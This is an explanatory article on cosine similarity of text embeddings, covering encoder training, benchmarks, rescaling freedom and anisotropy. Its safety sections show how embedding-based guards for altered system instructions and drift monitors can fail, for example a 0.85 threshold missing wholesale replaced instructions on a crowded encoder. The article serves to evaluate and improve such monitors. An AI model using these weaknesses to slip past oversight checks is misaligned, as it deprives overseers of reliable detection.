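# Cosine similarity of text embeddings: what it measures, where it misleads, and its use as a safety metric

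## How text becomes a vector and what the cosine measures

A text embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model called an encoder computes from a piece of text. Engineers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Programs usually compare two texts by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors and ranges from -1 to 1. Search engines use it to rank documents, chatbots use it to find background passages before they answer, and researchers use it to sort large collections of text. It has also become common in AI safety, where people use it to check whether someone has altered a system's instructions, whether a model's answers have changed over time, or whether many models give much the same reply.

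### Word counts and the formula

The simplest encoder counts words. In *Semantics at an Angle*, Kisung You (2025) traces the use of cosine similarity on text to the 1970s, when a document-retrieval system called SMART represented each document by how often each word occurred in it. Suppose the vocabulary is "loan", "interest" and "violin". A text that contains "loan" three times and "interest" four times becomes the vector (3, 4, 0). A second text, with those two counts swapped, becomes (4, 3, 0). A third contains only "violin", five times, and becomes (0, 0, 5).

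The formula for two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the entries in matching positions and adds the results. The denominator multiplies the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the first two texts, the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Neither text shares a word with the violin text, so the dot product and cosine are 0 for both of those pairs. The group's homogeneity is the mean cosine over all three pairs, (0.96 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.32.

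Because the cosine divides by the vectors' lengths, it depends only on their directions. Pasting the first text twice into one document gives the vector (6, 8, 0), whose cosine with (3, 4, 0) is exactly 1. This is useful when searching by word counts, since a long document should not rank lower than a short one on the same subject because of its length. In the learned vectors described below, length can carry information, such as how informative a word is or how certain a model is of a match, and You points out that the cosine discards it. Many encoders rescale every vector to length 1 before returning it, in which case the cosine equals the dot product.

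Word counts are never negative, so the cosine between two count vectors cannot fall below 0. Learned vectors have negative entries, so their cosine can in principle reach -1. At -1 the vectors point in opposite directions, but the texts do not necessarily have opposite meanings.

### From words to whole texts

Counting words misses synonyms, so a text about a doctor and a text about a physician may share no words and score 0. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth proposed that the words around a word characterize it, and Word2vec, a toolkit from 2013, turned this idea into a training procedure. It gives every word a vector and adjusts the vectors until a word has a high dot product with the words that occur near it and a low one with words drawn at random. "Doctor" and "physician" both occur near "patient" and "hospital", so their vectors end up close together. So do the vectors of "hot" and "cold",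 which also occur in similar sentences. Similar context is only a proxy for similar meaning, and later encoders have some of the same problem.

Word2vec also gives "club" the same vector in a sentence about golf as in one about sandwiches. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, removed that limit. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector, and then revises every vector layer by layer using the vectors around it. In BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, "club" gets different vectors in the two sentences.

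That produces one vector per token, but comparing texts requires one vector per text. The most common solution is mean pooling, which averages the token vectors. For example, EmbeddingGemma 2, an encoder that Google released in October 2026, passes the tokens through 24 transformer layers, which represent each token as 512 numbers. It then averages the token vectors, maps the average to 768 numbers and rescales the result to length 1 (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*). Harrier, a Microsoft model that topped a leading benchmark in April 2026, instead uses only the last token's vector, according to Microsoft's model card, *harrier oss v1 27b*.

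Pooling alone does not make a good encoder. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) showed that cosines between averaged BERT token vectors tracked human judgment worse than cosines between averages of older, context-free word vectors. Reimers and Gurevych fixed this by training BERT further on pairs of sentences until the pooled vectors became comparable. The result was the model for today's sentence encoders.

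Sentence-BERT was attractive partly for its speed. BERT could already judge the similarity of two sentences by processing them together, but finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes 49,995,000 runs of the model, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence once, which takes about five seconds for all 10,000, and computing all the cosines then takes about a hundredth of a second. The drawback is that it compresses each text independently of the texts it will be compared with, and later comparisons can't recover any information lost in the compression.

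### Contrastive training

Most current encoders learn through some form of contrastive training. The builders start with pairs of texts that they want to count as matches, such as a question and a passage that answers it, or a sentence and its translation. One text in each pair is the query q, and the other is its match d+. The training program then gathers texts that should not match q. Most of these need no extra collection, because the program processes many pairs in one batch and can use the other queries' matches as non-matches for q. Builders often add "hard negatives", texts that resemble a match without being one.

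The encoder turns all of these into vectors, and the program computes the cosine between q and every candidate d₁, d₂ and so on, the true match included. It then scores the encoder with this loss:

loss = -log [ exp(cos(q, d+)/t) / Σ exp(cos(q, dᵢ)/t) ]

The fraction is the true match's share of the total weight. The temperature t, a small positive number, sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. With t = 0.05 and three candidates, an untrained encoder might give the true match a cosine of 0.6, a hard negative 0.8 and an unrelated text 0.2. The true match then gets under 2% of the weight, and the loss is about 4.02. The program adjusts the encoder's parameters to lower the loss, then goes on to the next batch. Once the encoder gives the true match 0.8 and the hard negative 0.6, the true match's share is 98% and the loss is about 0.02.

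Microsoft reports training Harrier first on more than 2 billion loosely matched examples, then on over 10 million higher-quality ones, including some that GPT-5 wrote for the purpose.

This loss rewards gaps between cosines, whatever their absolute values. Adding 0.15 to all three cosines in the example, which makes them 0.95, 0.75 and 0.35, leaves the loss unchanged because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. The loss also tends to spread texts apart over the whole space, as You notes, and this puts some downward pressure on the cosines of unrelated texts. But it contains no target value for any pair, so nothing in it makes 0.8 the boundary between "same" and "different".

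Schechter Vera and colleagues evidently saw this as a problem, since they added two penalties to the training of EmbeddingGemma 2 to address it. One applies to matches and hard negatives whose cosines fall outside set limits. They say it is meant to calibrate the absolute scores for tasks that use a threshold, meaning a fixed cosine at which a system makes a decision. The other penalizes large positive or negative dot products between random texts, which moves those pairs towards a cosine of 0. Both penalties are sensible, but the paper's ablation studies, which remove or swap one ingredient at a time, test other parts of the design, so how much the penalties improve calibration is an open question.

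### What an encoder learns to ignore

Training teaches the encoder to ignore the differences between the two texts in each matched pair. An encoder trained on sentences and their translations learns to ignore which language a text is in. One trained on questions and answers learns to give a question and its answer similar vectors, even though they don't mean the same thing.

Reimers and Gurevych trained versions of Sentence-BERT on different data, which taught them different notions of similarity. The main version learned from about a million sentence pairs that annotators had labelled as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Training therefore encouraged that encoder to keep contradictory sentences apart. Another version learned from Wikipedia, where two sentences from the same section of an article counted as alike and a sentence from a different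 section of that article counted as unlike. In one example, a sentence saying that the broadcaster Alice Arnold joined the BBC's radio drama company in 1988 is paired with one saying that she gained media attention in 2012, and a sentence saying that she plays golf is the unlike one. The first two sentences are not paraphrases, but they count as alike under the rule that generated the data. The encoder got about 80% of unseen triplets right.

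A third dataset uses a stricter definition of similarity. It contains arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, and two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. Averaged word vectors had a correlation of 34 with the annotators' judgments, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The smaller Sentence-BERT model reached 74 after training on such arguments, but only 51 when Reimers and Gurevych trained it on two of the topics and tested it on the third. An encoder may therefore learn the right notion of similarity only for the subjects it was trained on.

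Cosine similarity combines three relations between sentences into one number. "The court upheld the ban" has the same meaning as "The judges let the prohibition stand." It shares a topic and nearly all its words with "The court struck down the ban," which reports the opposite outcome. It is related to "Lawyers packed the public gallery" but not similar to it, just as a car is related to a road. Treating all of these sentences as close works well for search, since someone who looks up the ban may want any of them. But a safety monitor meant to detect a change from "upheld" to "struck down" requires the sentences with opposite outcomes to be far apart, and encoders often fail to separate sentences that differ by a negation or a reversal.

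Some recent encoders let the user specify which relation between texts the vectors should capture. EmbeddingGemma 2 accepts a short prefix describing the task, with one wording for search queries and another for the documents to be searched. The same sentence gets a different vector with a different prefix, so a cosine from such an encoder means little unless the prefix is recorded.

### Human ratings and benchmarks

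The standard test of whether cosines track meaning is semantic textual similarity (STS). Annotators rate how close in meaning pairs of sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. The tester then computes the cosine between the embeddings of each pair, and the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosines. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's in this literature, depends only on order. It is 1 if the ratings and the cosines rank the pairs in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Papers usually multiply it by 100.

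Across seven such datasets, Reimers and Gurevych found an average correlation of 54.81 for plain averages of BERT's token vectors and 61.32 for averages of vectors from GloVe, a context-free method from the same period as word2vec. The larger Sentence-BERT model, trained on the entailment data but no STS ratings, reached 76.55. Training on ratings as well raised the larger model's score from 79.23 to 86.10 on the one dataset where they tried it. A BERT of the same size that processed both sentences together scored 88.77 on that dataset. Compressing each text separately therefore lowers the score by only a few points, at least on short sentences like these.

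Two encoders can both have a high rank correlation with human ratings and still put their cosines on different scales. For example, if people rated three sentence pairs 1, 3 and 5, one encoder might give them cosines of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.80, and another 0.80, 0.86 and 0.93. Both encoders order the pairs correctly and score a perfect 100, yet 0.80 is the first encoder's value for a near-paraphrase and the second's for two sentences with hardly anything in common. A threshold of 0.75 tuned on the first encoder would pass only the pair rated 5 there, but all three pairs on the second.

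STS is now a small part of much larger benchmarks. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, MTEB, also tests search, clustering, classification and the matching of translations, among other tasks. The paper on its multilingual extension, *MMTEB*, describes more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Leaderboards use subsets of these. On the 131 tasks of the multilingual board, Microsoft reported an average of 74.3 for the largest version of Harrier, and first place as of April 6, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2* page lists 69.9 for Google's large encoder, and EmbeddingGemma 2, which is small enough to run on a phone, scores 61.4. The top ten models at Harrier's release, as listed in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*, produced vectors of between 1,024 and 5,376 numbers.

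These rankings are less precise than they appear. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) stresses that the order of the models depends on how one combines scores from tasks with different metrics. *MTEB-PT* (2026), a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, tested 93 models and could not statistically separate the top six. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the multilingual ranking over the 55 models that appear on both. A more basic problem for safety work is that a high average reflects performance across many tasks, while a monitor needs an encoder that is good at one thing, often one that no task in the benchmark isolates.

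### Three uses in safety work

The most direct use compares the cosine between two texts with a threshold. A guard might store the embedding of a system's approved instructions, embed the current instructions before each run, and raise an alarm if the cosine drops below 0.85. A hallucination check might do the same with a model's answer and the document it is supposed to be based on. This use depends entirely on the cosine's absolute level, which contrastive training only loosely constrains.

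A monitor can also measure distance from a baseline. Someone collects a model's answers to a fixed set of questions in January and again in June, then reports how far the embeddings have moved, usually as 1 minus the cosine. With the vectors from the start of this section, a January answer at (3, 4, 0) and a June answer at (4, 3, 0) give a drift of 0.04, and a June answer at (0, 0, 5) gives a drift of 1. Real cases fall in between. A drift of 0.04 is hard to interpret without knowing how much two answers differ when the model has not changed, and that difference is rarely zero because most language models pick their words partly at random.

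The remaining use is measuring homogeneity, the mean cosine over all pairs of texts in a group. Researchers use it to study whether different models write alike or whether a community's opinions are converging. The mean doesn't show how similarity varies within the group. The toy group, with two near-duplicates and an outsider, scored 0.32, but so would three texts that each had a cosine of 0.32 with the other two. Homogeneity also depends on the encoder's scale, as a threshold does. If one encoder gives every pair a cosine 0.15 higher than another encoder does, homogeneity is 0.15 higher for the same texts, so a score is informative only when compared with another group's score from the same encoder.

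### How to judge a detector

Suppose a guard processes nine edits to a system's instructions and treats a low cosine with the original text as suspicious. A person has checked what each edit did. Four edits changed what the system is allowed to do, and their cosines are 0.70, 0.82, 0.92 and 0.96. The other five were harmless rewordings, with cosines of 0.84, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a random harmful edit as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Four harmful and five harmless edits make 20 pairs. The harmful edits at 0.70 and 0.82 are below all five harmless ones, so all ten of their pairs are ranked correctly. The harmful edit at 0.92 is ranked correctly in three pairs and the one at 0.96 in two. The total is 15 out of 20, an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation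 would give 1.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working guard needs one. At a threshold of 0.85, the guard flags the harmful edits at 0.70 and 0.82 and misses the other two, so it catches half of them. It also flags the harmless rewording at 0.84. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, here one in five, or 20%. At that rate, a thousand harmless edits would produce about 200 false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases flagged and the share of harmless cases not flagged, which here is (50% + 80%)/2 = 65%. Plain accuracy is misleading when harmful cases are rare. If 5 edits in 100 are harmful, a guard that never flags anything has 95% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy, the same as random guessing.

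At a threshold of 0.60, the guard flags nothing and misses all four harmful edits. Its AUROC is still 0.75, because the ranking has not changed. A system can therefore have a respectable AUROC in a paper and still catch nothing when deployed.

The null is the set of values that a measure takes when the effect it is meant to detect is absent. In the example, the null is the scores of the five harmless rewordings, which range from 0.84 to 0.98. A new edit at 0.90 falls inside that range, which is no reason for alarm but also no assurance that the edit is harmless, as the edits at 0.92 and 0.96 show. A new edit at 0.80 falls below the range, but five values are too few to set an alarm threshold, because a sixth harmless rewording would have a one in six chance of scoring the lowest of the six.

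The average cosine between unrelated texts, called the random-pair baseline, has to be measured for each encoder on the kind of text in question. Real encoders seldom spread texts evenly across all directions, so this baseline can be far above 0. Vectors pointing in random directions in 768 dimensions, by contrast, have an average cosine of 0 and typically deviate from it by only about 0.04. Judged against those figures, a cosine of 0.3 between two texts would look like overwhelming evidence of a connection, even if the encoder gives unrelated texts similar scores.

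## Why the same trained model can give different cosines

For some models, training doesn't determine the angles between the vectors, so the cosines can change while every prediction stays the same. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), working at Netflix, proved this for a simple kind of recommender system in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They were concerned that engineers often train a model to predict what each user will choose, then reuse its vectors to find similar items.

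### The model and its free rescaling

The data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, say a film. An entry is 1 if the user watched the film and 0 otherwise. The model, a form of matrix factorization, approximates this table by

X ≈ X A Bᵀ

A and B each have one row per film and k columns, where k is usually much smaller than the number of films. Each row of B is a film's embedding. Each row of XA is a user's embedding, which is the sum of the rows of A for the films that the user watched. The model's predicted score for a user and a film is the dot product of their embeddings.

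Training minimizes the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty on large numbers. The penalty, known as regularization, keeps the model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compare two common versions, where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets the penalty's strength:

Joint penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Separate penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

With the joint penalty, A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Multiplying a column of A by a nonzero number and dividing the matching column of B by the same number therefore leaves the product, the error, the penalty and every prediction unchanged. The number can be different for each of the k dimensions. In matrix notation, (AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ABᵀ for any invertible diagonal matrix D.

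Suppose k = 2, two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (3, 1). The table below shows the effect of dividing one coordinate of both films by 10 and multiplying the user's matching coordinate by 10.

| Film vectors | User vector | Predicted scores | Cosine between the films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | (3, 10) | 4 and 2 | 0.98 |
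| (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) | (30, 1) | 4 and 2 | −0.98 |

The joint penalty gives training no reason to prefer any of these rows. Depending on the row, the films look unrelated, nearly identical or nearly opposite. Cosines between users change in the same way. (Rotating all the vectors together also leaves the predictions alone, but it leaves the cosines alone too, so it does no harm.)

When k equals the number of films, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different films exactly 0. Another makes the cosines between users equal to those computed from the raw table, so training has no effect on them.

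### A unique answer that depends on a setting

The separate penalty removes this freedom because it grows with the size of the user vectors and the film vectors individually. For the user and two films in the table, the squared entries add up to 14 in the top row, about 111 in the middle row and about 903 in the bottom row. Over a whole dataset, the penalty is lowest when, in each dimension, the squared entries of all the users have the same sum as those of all the films. This condition fixes the scaling and therefore the cosines.

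The cosines still depend on λ, though. Steck and colleagues write the solution in terms of a singular value decomposition, which splits X into separate viewing patterns, each with a strength σ. The separate penalty multiplies each pattern's entries in the film vectors by √(σ − λ) and drops any pattern whose strength is λ or less. Take two films that start at (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two patterns with strengths 10 and 2. Their cosine is

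[(10 − λ) − (2 − λ)] / [(10 − λ) + (2 − λ)] = 8 / (12 − 2λ)

The cosine is 0.67 for λ = 0, 0.80 for λ = 1 and 1.00 for λ = 2, where the pattern that distinguished the films has disappeared. Engineers usually choose λ to get good predictions, and the similarity scores are a side effect. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best ones for judging similarity. The separate penalty is not an obvious replacement, since they cite earlier experiments in which the joint penalty predicted held-out data better.

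### The simulation and the remedies

Steck and colleagues knew of no good measure of semantic similarity to test against, so they simulated data with a known answer. They assigned 1,000 items to five clusters and generated the choices of 20,000 users, each with random preferences among the clusters. They then trained models with k = 50 and plotted the cosines between all the items. Three plots used different scalings of the joint-penalty solution, and one used the separate penalty. The plots looked very different, even though the scalings were not extreme. Steck and colleagues compared the plots by eye and gave no score for how well each recovered the clusters, so the simulation is better evidence that the scaling matters than of which scaling to use.

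They propose three remedies. The most direct is to train the model on cosines. Another is to compare users by their predicted scores instead of their embeddings. The user in the table has the same predicted scores, (4, 2), in every row, so the scaling can't affect a cosine between two users' lists of scores. The third is to correct for the popularity of items before or during training, for example by standardizing each column of X, instead of relying on the cosine to normalize the vectors afterwards.

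### Does this apply to text?

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, had already made a broader version of the argument for text. Word2vec and GloVe also learn two sets of vectors, one for words and one for contexts, through their dot products. Applying any invertible matrix to the word vectors and its inverse to the context vectors leaves these dot products unchanged, so the dimensions can mix as well as stretch. For 300-dimensional vectors, this leaves 45,149 degrees of freedom that affect cosines, after discounting rotations and changes of overall scale.

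To see how much this could matter, Carrington and colleagues searched for the 300 scaling factors that made cosines best match human similarity ratings. On WordSim-353, a set of 353 rated word pairs, rescaling raised word2vec's rank correlation with the ratings from 0.700 to 0.797. That gain is surely inflated, because the search tuned the 300 factors on the same pairs used for scoring, and they warn that the factors may do worse on other data. When they scaled GloVe randomly, the scores varied widely and the original vectors scored near the top of the range, so training evidently doesn't pick a scaling at random, even though it may permit arbitrary ones.

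Steck and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that the problem may be worse in deep networks, because different layers often have different kinds of regularization, each with its own effect on the scaling. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a relevant theorem for networks that turn dot products into probabilities, a family in which it includes BERT and GPT-3. If two such networks assign the same probabilities, and the possible outputs are varied enough, then an invertible linear map converts one network's final vectors into the other's. Roeder and colleagues present this as good news about reproducibility, and for many purposes it is, but a linear map can stretch some directions more than others, so the theorem allows two networks with identical predictions to have different cosines. Mean pooling doesn't remove this difference,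 because averaging the stretched vectors gives the same result as stretching the average.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted a linear map into small, already trained image classifiers and put its inverse into the next layer. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between images changed by an average of 0.13 in a network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in one for small photographs. With a map that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, about 37% of the photographs got a different nearest neighbour. Cain didn't test transformers, and because he inserted the maps by hand, the results show only that such changes are possible.

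*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) compares two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After the two sets of vectors were aligned as closely as possible using only rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform scaling, the average remaining error was 0.150, as a fraction of the width of the space that the vectors occupied. Allowing any linear map lowered it only to 0.131. If the two runs had stretched their dimensions very differently, the linear map should have reduced the error much more, as it did for another pair of models, from 0.109 to 0.036. These are errors in the positions of vectors, so they don't translate directly into errors in cosines, but they suggest that some pairs of models differ much more than others in how they stretch their dimensions.

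### Training on the cosine itself

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the proof by Steck and colleagues but argues that the problem comes from how people train the vectors. If training forces every film vector to have length 1, the coordinates can no longer be rescaled freely. For example, shrinking the second coordinate of (0.71, 0.71) tenfold gives (0.71, 0.07), which has length 0.71 instead of 1. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't change the angles between them. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) become slightly shorter, but their cosine is still 0.98.

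Bouhsine's proof needs the items to be sufficiently varied. If the only films are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), one can rescale them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both vectors still have length 1, and rescaling the user vectors in the opposite way keeps every dot product the same, but the cosine between the films rises from 0 to 0.5. Adding a third film at (1, 0) rules this out, because the same rescaling would make its vector longer than 1. A real collection, with thousands of items pointing in many directions, should also rule out such rescalings.

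Steck and colleagues attribute the problem to the freedom in the learned vectors, and one of their remedies is to train on cosines. Bouhsine reads their earlier paper as a warning against cosine similarity in general, but the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

Most current text encoders are already trained with a contrastive loss that takes cosines as its input, so a stretch that changed the cosines between queries and passages would generally change the loss too. The proof about matrix factorization therefore doesn't apply to the final vectors of these encoders, and it isn't evidence that all embedding cosines are arbitrary.

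The choice of vectors matters. As You notes, OpenAI's and Google's embedding services returned vectors of length 1 as of April 2025, but one can't tell from a vector's length whether it was normalized during training or only at the end. The protection also covers only the vectors that entered the loss, so vectors from an earlier layer of the same encoder can still have the freedom that Cain exploited.

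The original Sentence-BERT had the same freedom as the recommender, so Bouhsine is too generous in listing sentence encoders among the safe cases. Sentence-BERT's main version learned to label sentence pairs through a classifier that received the two vectors and their entry-by-entry absolute difference. Stretching a dimension of the sentence vectors and shrinking the classifier's matching weights could change the cosines but would leave every label the same. The model's cosines still tracked human ratings well. With this freedom, training doesn't guarantee good cosines, and only a comparison with human judgments can show whether they are bad.

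### What the builders still choose

An encoder trained on cosines can't be freely rescaled afterward, but a second training run might still produce different cosines. Nelson and colleagues cite a theorem that contrastive training determines the vectors up to rotations and similar rigid changes. But the theorem depends on an assumption about how the matched pairs vary, which nobody can check without knowing the true factors behind the data.

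The scale of the cosines also depends on the temperature t in the contrastive loss. Suppose a true match has a cosine of 0.8 and the only non-match has 0.7. At t = 0.01, the match outweighs the non-match by about 22,000 to 1 and the loss is almost zero, so training barely pushes them further apart. At t = 0.1, the ratio is only 2.7 to 1 and the loss is 0.31, so training continues to separate them. Reaching 22,000 to 1 at that temperature would require a gap of 1.0. An encoder trained at a low temperature can therefore rank texts very well while keeping all its cosines in a narrow band.

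The choice of non-matches determines which texts training pushes apart, and how often. Word2vec samples non-matches in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another is a non-match only 1,000 times as often. Steck and colleagues credit word2vec's impressive word similarities partly to this kind of correction for popularity, but the exponent is a design decision, and a different one would give different vectors. Builders of sentence encoders make a similar decision when they choose hard negatives, since training does not penalize a high cosine between two texts unless some training pair leads the encoder to separate them. The matched pairs matter at least as much, because they determine which notion of similarity the encoder learns, as with the versions of Sentence-BERT trained on different data.

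## Why unrelated sentences can score above 0.9

Two unrelated sentences can have a cosine close to 1, even if training has determined all the angles between an encoder's embeddings. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the random-pair baseline of 19 encoders on sentences from seven standard datasets. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had a baseline of 0.996 with mean pooling.

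The table shows nine of the encoders. The last column gives the share of the embeddings' total variance that falls in a single dimension.

| Encoder | Contrastive training | Random-pair baseline | Variance in the largest dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa | no | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| ELECTRA | no | 0.907 | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 0.753 | 14.1% |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
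| BERT | no | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| BGE-large | yes | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.016 | 0.3% |

This crowding of embeddings into a few directions is called anisotropy. If the vectors spread evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two random sentences would be 0, and all-mpnet-base comes close to that. A cosine of 0.7 is good evidence that two sentences are related if it comes from all-mpnet-base, but it would be far below the average for random sentences if it came from RoBERTa.

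### How a shared direction raises every cosine

Suppose every embedding has length 1 and is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One part is the same for every text and has squared length a. The remainder depends on the text and has squared length 1 − a. Two embeddings are then

u = √a m + √(1 − a) r

v = √a m + √(1 − a) s

where m, r and s have length 1, and m is perpendicular to both r and s. When we multiply these out, the terms that mix m with r or s vanish, which leaves

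cos(u, v) = a + (1 − a)(r · s)

For unrelated texts, the remainders are independent, so r · s averages 0 and the cosine averages a. If a = 0.9, unrelated texts score 0.90 on average, and a paraphrase with r · s = 0.6 scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. Without the shared part, the same two pairs would score 0 and 0.6. The shared part therefore compresses the range from unrelated to identical texts into scores between 0.9 and 1.

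This is a serious problem for a fixed threshold. On this encoder, a guard that raises an alarm when similarity falls below 0.85 would do so only if r · s fell below −0.5. If someone replaced the system's instructions with a page from a cookbook, the guard would probably not raise an alarm.

The derivation also gives a way to estimate the baseline without comparing every pair of embeddings. When many embeddings are averaged, the remainders largely cancel and the shared part remains, so the squared length of the average is approximately a.

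If a is the same for every text, the ranking of pairs doesn't change, since 0.96 is still more than 0.90. The ranking can be wrong when a varies. For example, two unrelated texts with a = 0.95 score 0.95, which ranks them above two paraphrases with a = 0.85 and remainders whose cosine similarity is 0.6, since those score 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.94. A high baseline and an uneven baseline are therefore separate problems that need different remedies.

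### What researchers found in BERT and GPT-2

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the crowding in each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. The measure was the average cosine between randomly sampled words in different contexts, taken from sentences in the STS datasets. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, the last. Higher layers were generally more crowded in BERT and ELMo too, although BERT's second-to-last layer was more crowded than its last. The only layer without crowding was ELMo's input layer, which doesn't use context.

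These baselines can reverse the meaning of a result. If a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, context seems to hardly affect them. But if two random words average 0.99, occurrences of the same word are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the baseline from each measurement. This puts unrelated pairs at 0 but leaves the scale compressed, so the paraphrase in the example above gets 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06. Dividing that difference by 1 − a recovers the 0.6.

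Ethayarajh suggested that crowding might be inherent in how these models use context, or at least a by-product of it. The newer sentence encoders are evidence against its being inherent. All-mpnet-base uses context in every layer, but the baseline of its final vectors is 0.016.

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a cause for the crowding of a model's vocabulary vectors, the vectors it stores for individual words. To predict the next word, the model summarizes the context in a vector h, called the hidden state. It gives each word a probability p, which rises with the dot product of h and that word's vector w. Each training step then changes the word vectors as follows:

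For the word that came next: w moves by +step × (1 − p) × h

For every other word: w moves by −step × p × h

A word that occurs once in a million positions moves towards a hidden state once and away from one 999,999 times. Each move away is tiny, but the moves are nearly the same for all rare words. If the hidden states all lie on one side of the space, some direction points away from all of them, and the rare words drift that way together. Gao and colleagues prove that such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden states equals zero. They argue that layer normalization, a standard step that rescales and shifts the vectors in a transformer, makes this almost certain in practice.

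In an English-German translation model, nearly all cosines between word vectors were positive. Adding the average cosine to the loss as a penalty improved translation into German from 27.30 to 28.38 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and translation into English from 31.00 to 31.93.

The theory is convincing for vocabulary vectors, but it can't fully explain the crowding in BERT. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured a baseline cosine similarity of only 0.066 in BERT's input layer and 0.506 in layer 11, so most of the crowding arises between those layers.

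Most of the baseline, the average cosine between random pairs, can come from a few dimensions. The cosine is a sum over dimensions, in which dimension i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖). Timkey and van Schijndel calculated each dimension's share of the baseline for 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four transformers with 768 dimensions each. If every dimension contributed equally, each would account for 0.13% of the total. In GPT-2's last layer, a single dimension contributed 76% of a baseline of 0.885, and three dimensions contributed 97%. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension contributed 88%. In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. After they removed the five largest contributors, no layer of any model had a baseline above 0.25.

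A dimension with a large constant value would only raise all the cosines together. To test whether these dimensions also affected which pairs looked similar, Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines before and after deleting them. In layer 11 of BERT, after one dimension was deleted, cosines from the remaining 767 explained less than 5% of the variance in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after deleting one dimension and 23% after deleting three. The large values in these dimensions varied between embeddings, and the similarity scores depended mostly on a handful of numbers.

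The dominant dimensions often reflected trivial features, such as whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99. For tokens in other positions, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. Setting the dominant dimensions to zero in the last layer hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, even though those dimensions determined most of the cosine. This mismatch was smaller in BERT.

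Mean pooling can raise the baseline further, because averaging preserves the shared part while the remainders partly cancel. For example, if 20 token vectors each have a = 0.885 and independent remainders, their average has a = 0.885 / (0.885 + 0.115/20) = 0.994. Tokens in a real sentence aren't independent, but the result is close to the 0.996 that Parupudi measured for GPT-2 sentences.

### Frequent words score too low

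Crowding makes unrelated texts look similar, but the cosine can also be too low for words that mean the same thing. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) showed this for common words in BERT. The paper used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "avoid" is labelled as having the same meaning in avoiding gamblers and avoiding a ball, while "carry" is labelled as having different meanings in carrying camping gear and sound that carries over water.

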